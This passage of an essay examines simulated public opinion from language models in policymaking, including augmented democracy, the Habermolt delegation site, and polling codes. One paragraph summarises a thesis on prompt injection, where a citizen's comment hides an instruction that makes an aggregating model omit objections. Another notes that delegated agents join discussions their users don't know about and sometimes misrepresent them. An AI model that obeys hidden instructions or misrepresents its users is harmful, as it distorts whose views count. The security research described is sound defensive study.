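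*AGORA* (2026) makes similarly modest use of simulated discussion in transport planning. Its agents propose, criticise and vote on plans so that researchers can see how strongly changes in the process affect the outcome. The paper explicitly doesn't aim for realistic behaviour.

Nobody has yet shown that simulated discussions produce the arguments that citizens would make. Jang and colleagues couldn't test this because they had survey data on people's opinions but no record of their arguments. The agents may repeat points from published debates and miss those that people rarely write down. Researchers could compare the reasons people give in recordings of a real deliberative poll with those from simulated discussions of the same briefing. They should also compare the recorded reasons with those a single model lists when asked for the best arguments on each side. In Jang and colleagues' study,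 agents' justifications for their views scored at least as high in the sealed monologues as in the discussions, so the ministry may not need a simulated discussion to get a good list of arguments.

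## Would an accurate simulation be enough to justify a public decision?

Simulations of parents currently make many errors, both about what parents think now and about what they would think after a discussion. Suppose these errors disappeared, and the ministry had a machine that correctly predicted how every parent would answer any question. The machine predicts that 58% would support the child benefit plan, and the minister announces the change the next morning without anyone having asked any parents. If there is still something wrong with her decision, inaccuracy can't be the reason.

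### Predicting an election and holding one

If the machine also predicted how everyone would vote in a general election, and who would stay at home, the government could cancel the election and install the predicted winner. The same party would take office as if the election had been held, but hardly anyone would say that the country had elected it.

One reason is that votes decide an election, while a forecast only describes what they would decide. A voter who changes her mind in the polling booth changes the count, but if a forecast replaces the vote, changing her mind has no effect. Another reason is that people can check an election. Parties send observers to the count and can ask for a recount, whereas only the people who run the machine would know what it had predicted. The thought experiment assumes that the machine is right, but not that they report its result honestly. The public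 would also have to hold an election to find out whether the machine was still accurate.

The ministry's case is different, because asking parents about child benefit doesn't decide anything. Parliament gives the minister the power to change the benefit, and she may do so even if most parents object. What parents lose when nobody asks them therefore depends on what being asked would have given them.

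### What would parents lose?

Policymakers who replaced a survey with an accurate simulation would lose little in terms of consent, because a survey wouldn't have obtained it and most policies don't need the agreement of each person affected. Consent matters when people's answers themselves make the decision. If a landlord needed signatures from 70% of tenants before renovating a building, the landlord would still have to collect them, even with a perfect forecast that 75% would sign.

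People would also lose the chance to change their minds, which is more serious. Suppose 35% of parents accept the cut for older children today, and the machine correctly predicts that 60% would accept it after a weekend of discussion. If the minister made the cut and cited the 60%, she would be imposing it on parents, most of whom still oppose it, and justifying it with a discussion that never took place. Parents would not have heard her reasons, and she would not have had to give any.

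Parents would also lose some of their power to contest the question. A real parent can ask why the money has to come from older children. A perfect simulation could predict that objection if officials let simulated parents answer freely, but officials could ignore it without anyone else knowing. A real parent who feels ignored can write to a newspaper or organise other parents.

Accountability for a policy depends more on how the government works than on whether it consulted people. A minister is responsible for her policy whether she relied on a survey, a simulation or her own judgement. Even if a simulation predicted public opinion perfectly, she would still have to defend the policy, because a majority can support an unfair plan. The risk of using a simulation is that she will claim the model made the decision.

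### Three preconditions

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) aims to prevent losses like these. It accepts that simulations built from language models could be useful to governments, but sets three conditions for using them in decisions with serious consequences.

The first condition Luo and colleagues set is that officials must not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. A model learns from records shaped by past inequality, so even a correct prediction can carry that inequality into new policy. Suppose a benefit office has always turned away people without a fixed address. An accurate model would predict few claims from homeless people, and the ministry might budget for few. The forecast would be right because the office was treating homeless people badly. Luo and colleagues add that a result officials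 first accept as provisional can become the baseline for later models.

Luo and colleagues also argue that nobody can independently check such simulations, because the historical data come from discriminatory policies. This seems too strong, since researchers can still ask members of the group what they think now. Luo and colleagues themselves require developers to check the model against what the community reports and to state which differences within the group it can't capture.

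The second condition is that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. Otherwise, developers unfairly benefit from people's experience without their consent and give nothing back. Affected people may also notice mistaken assumptions that technical reviewers miss. Participation matters politically too, because a simulation can make a dispute about values look technical. Whether younger children deserve more than older ones is a question about what society owes its members. If it is treated as a question about model outputs, people who can't examine the model have to defer to those who can.

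Luo and colleagues argue that those affected should do more than see the finished results. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, help check it, and have a formal opportunity to dispute what the results mean. But a ministry that has brought parents together to design a simulation could ask them about the plan directly, so the simulation would save money only if the ministry then used it for many more questions. Luo and colleagues also count any difference between the model and a community's reports as a failure of the model, but parents of toddlers and parents of teenagers may report different things. The ordinary microsimulations that ministries use to estimate the cost of benefit reforms would also fail the requirement to involve those affected, yet few people object to them. This may be because they calculate what a household would receive and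 aren't presented as speaking for it.

The third condition is accountability. When a policy goes wrong, the developer, the official who commissioned the simulation and the minister can each blame the others. US discrimination law gives people a remedy only if they can trace a decision to someone identifiable, which is hard when nobody has recorded who chose the scenarios. Luo and colleagues therefore want a named person to be responsible for every important choice, checks by someone other than the commissioning body, and a formal way for affected people to challenge the simulation's use. They also propose that developers publish and update reports on how they built each simulation and how governments have used it. They don't report a trial of these rules.

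### When accuracy makes a model more dangerous

Better accuracy also makes a model more useful to anyone who wants to harm the people it describes. Luo and colleagues give the example of a crowd simulation, which can help officials plan an evacuation, as in the stadium project, or help an attacker cause as much harm as possible. A model of how immigrants respond to policy could help one government design better services for them and another find the most effective way to deport them.

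A ministry under pressure to save money could use an accurate simulation of disabled people to test 50 versions of a claim form, then choose the one that makes the most eligible people give up. Real claimants could refuse to take part in such a study or warn a journalist about it. They can't protect themselves this way when the simulation is already accurate, and they may not know that it exists.

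### The people whom consultations miss

Defenders of simulation can reply that these objections compare it with a kind of consultation that ministries seldom carry out. Officials often rely on newspaper columns, letters to MPs and their own families to guess what parents want. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* argues that in many cases AI will predict voters' answers at least as well as a human political expert.

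When ministries do consult, they mostly hear from people with time to reply. Focus groups have a similar problem. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo et al., 2026) notes that they usually have only six to ten members and tend to attract retirees, students and others with flexible schedules, as well as people who take part for the money.

An invented example shows how a simulation could help. Suppose parents who work shifts make up 30% of all parents but only 5% of those who reply to the child benefit consultation. If 70% of them support the plan, compared with 40% of other parents, real support is 49%, but the consultation will show about 42%. A simulation that put shift workers' support at 60%, ten points too low, and got the other parents right would show 46%, which is still closer to real support than the consultation's figure.

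The ministry could correct this fault without a simulation by giving each shift worker's reply more weight. That works only if the shift workers who replied think like those who didn't, and it can't help if none replied. The case for simulation is strongest when a group would otherwise be absent. A minister who has heard nothing from homeless parents might learn from a simulation that they have nowhere to receive letters about the benefit, and ask her officials to look into it.

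But to check the simulation, someone has to find and question at least some homeless parents, and officials can then ask those parents about the plan as well. The argument therefore supports adding simulated answers to a consultation that would otherwise miss people, but it gives a ministry no reason to cancel the consultation.

### An agent for every citizen

Some researchers want simulation to give people more say. In 2018 César Hidalgo proposed augmented democracy, in which each citizen trains a software agent that could vote on individual proposals for them. A Brazilian voter who likes one candidate's policy on medicines and the other's on privatisation has to vote for one candidate's whole programme. Her agent could support both policies, and she wouldn't have to study hundreds of proposals herself.

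Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested part of this idea. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers repeatedly chose between two proposals from a list of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on the choices and demographic details of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

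In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models did better than a rule that left-wing volunteers always choose proposals from Lula's programme and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. For choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction, the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

The models helped most when the researchers had data from very few people. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were among all 267. Adding the models' predictions of other volunteers' choices raised this to about 75%. The gain was much smaller when the researchers started with a quarter of the volunteers. These results don't measure opinion in Brazil as a whole, because the volunteers were not a representative sample.

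The models also made their individual predictions without seeing any of each person's own choices, so their accuracy measures how well a model can predict people of a similar background, not how well an agent trained by the citizen herself would do. All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without.

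Unequal accuracy can change the result of a vote. Suppose 55% of citizens support a proposal. If every agent votes as its owner would 77% of the time, the agents' votes will show

$$0.55\times0.77+0.45\times0.23\approx0.53$$

The margin shrinks, but the proposal still passes. If agents are right for only 70% of supporters and for 80% of opponents, the result is

$$0.55\times0.70+0.45\times0.20=0.475$$

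The proposal now fails, even though most citizens wanted it and most agents voted as the citizens they represent would have. Conservative proposals could fail this way if agents represented conservatives less accurately than other citizens.

Gudiño and colleagues say that language models are not ready for full systems of this kind. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate, but security is another weakness. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies attacks in which a participant writes text to manipulate a model that is combining people's opinions. For example, a comment on child benefit could hide an instruction to omit every objection from parents of teenagers. Such attacks can suppress some views, amplify others or redirect the consensus. The thesis also tests ways to resist them.

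### Habermolt: sending an agent to deliberate

Habermolt is a public website where people can already send an agent to take part in discussions for them. The agent interviews its user and keeps a written memory of her views. At intervals she sets, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it has enough information to represent her. It writes an opinion on her behalf and ranks the statements that other agents have proposed as a shared position. If an important view is missing, it can propose a statement itself. The site combines the rankings to choose the winning statement, and recalculates it whenever something changes.

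Representation by a personal agent answers some of the objections to simulating people without asking them. A user has chosen to be represented, unlike a parent whom a ministry simulates without telling her. She can read, correct or withdraw what her agent wrote, and a weekly email identifies the action most likely to have misrepresented her. Her agent can also propose a position that nobody had offered, which gives her some power to contest the options on offer.

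People rarely use that control. *Habermolt* reports that only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but many probably never looked. The system also lets agents join discussions that their users don't know about.

The agents' opinions also appear to have come partly from the language model. On a measure of similarity within each discussion, opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer records of a user's views didn't make her agent's opinions more distinctive.

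Correcting an agent doesn't fully repair its mistakes either. If a mother tells her agent that it has misunderstood her view of child benefit, the agent will use the correction in future discussions, but its earlier contributions will stay unchanged unless she finds and edits each one. The site also has no way to distinguish a corrected error from a change of mind. She may change her mind after reading the winning statement, but she wasn't there for the exchange of reasons. *Habermolt* leaves open whether delegated discussion can change people's views as taking part would.

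A ministry could require each parent to approve her agent's answer before it counted. The answer would then be hers, but she would have to spend time on every question, which the agent was meant to save her from doing. Without a rule like this, agents that misrepresent their users could distort a result while making it look as if thousands of people had taken part.

### When simulated opinion reaches the public

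A published simulation can also change the opinion it was supposed to measure. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies how political campaigns use technology, told Karpas that she worries about leaders asking AI what the public thinks and then repeating the answer to the public. People are often influenced somewhat by what they believe others think, so reporting a majority that doesn't exist could lead more people to adopt its view.

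Suppose 40% of parents support the child benefit plan, but newspapers report a simulated figure of 50%. If each report closes a tenth of the gap between real and reported opinion, support will rise to 41% after the first report and to about 46.5% after ten. The simulation's error, measured against a new survey, would then have fallen from 10 points to 3.5 only because public opinion had moved toward the simulated figure. Stromer-Galley raises this concern, but nobody knows how large the effect would be in practice. Polls of real people can influence opinion in the same way, but they start from what some people actually said.

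Published simulations can also affect later models. If an article reports a simulated finding that 50% of parents support the plan, a future model trained on that article may repeat the figure. The two simulations would then appear to agree independently, even though the second had copied the first. Labelling results as simulated helps only if the label is repeated with them. EMARKETER's *For marketers, synthetic audiences are the new focus groups* quotes a 13-year-old named Jordan on how people his age treat friendship, then explains that Jordan is an AI child from a published study. Without that explanation, the quotation would look like evidence about real children.

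### What do professional rules allow?

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the US pollsters' professional body, revised its *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June 2026. The code now states that AI-generated responses are not research participants, and that researchers shouldn't use words such as "poll" or "survey" for data created by AI. Researchers who include AI-generated responses in a public opinion study must identify them, explain how the responses were generated and report how many humans answered. AAPOR (2026) explained in its proposal to members that labelling the source shows how researchers collected the data and whether the data are authentic.

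Under the code, the ministry could still publish its table of simulated parents, but it couldn't call the table a survey. AAPOR expects all opinion researchers to follow the code, though only its members pledge to do so.

Pew Research Center goes further in its own work. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, says that real people answer its surveys and that it doesn't use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion. It tried digital twins only to test the method. Pew uses AI for other tasks, such as writing code and sorting written answers into categories, but its researchers decide what to study and take responsibility for the results.

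The most detailed guidance comes from Novelli and colleagues, who wrote theirs for political parties. It depends on the purpose of a focus group and on how much harm a wrong answer could do:

| Purpose | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Learning how voters form their views in conversation | A group of real people, with AI only assisting |
| Testing messages for internal learning | Simulated voters, with or without a basis in real data |
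| Testing messages for limited, reversible decisions | Simulated voters based on real data, with corrections from real people |
| Testing messages for advertising or targeting voters | The same corrections, plus a test on real people before the party uses the message |

Novelli and colleagues' general rule is that simulation may inform what a party tests but never what it finally endorses. A ministry following this rule could use simulated parents to reduce ten versions of the child benefit plan to three, but would then have to put those three to real parents. Novelli and colleagues also say parties should never present simulated findings as public opinion.

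They warn of "results shopping", where a faction orders simulations until one supports it. This would be easy because results can vary so much with the set-up. To guard against it, they suggest having one team commission a simulation and another interpret it, with an outside audit when the stakes are high. They also expect parties that rely on simulation to lose people who can tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm in a room of voters, and a party can't rebuild that skill in the middle of a campaign.

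Novelli and colleagues would forbid parties from using simulations, however accurate, to design attacks on a rival by simulating its voters, to find messages that discourage certain groups from voting, or to refine disinformation. The first ban is the hardest to defend, because parties already use polls to study their opponents' supporters and criticise each other's records. The other two aims are wrong whatever method a party uses, but simulation lets it test the messages in private. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that their prohibitions would need to be enforced.
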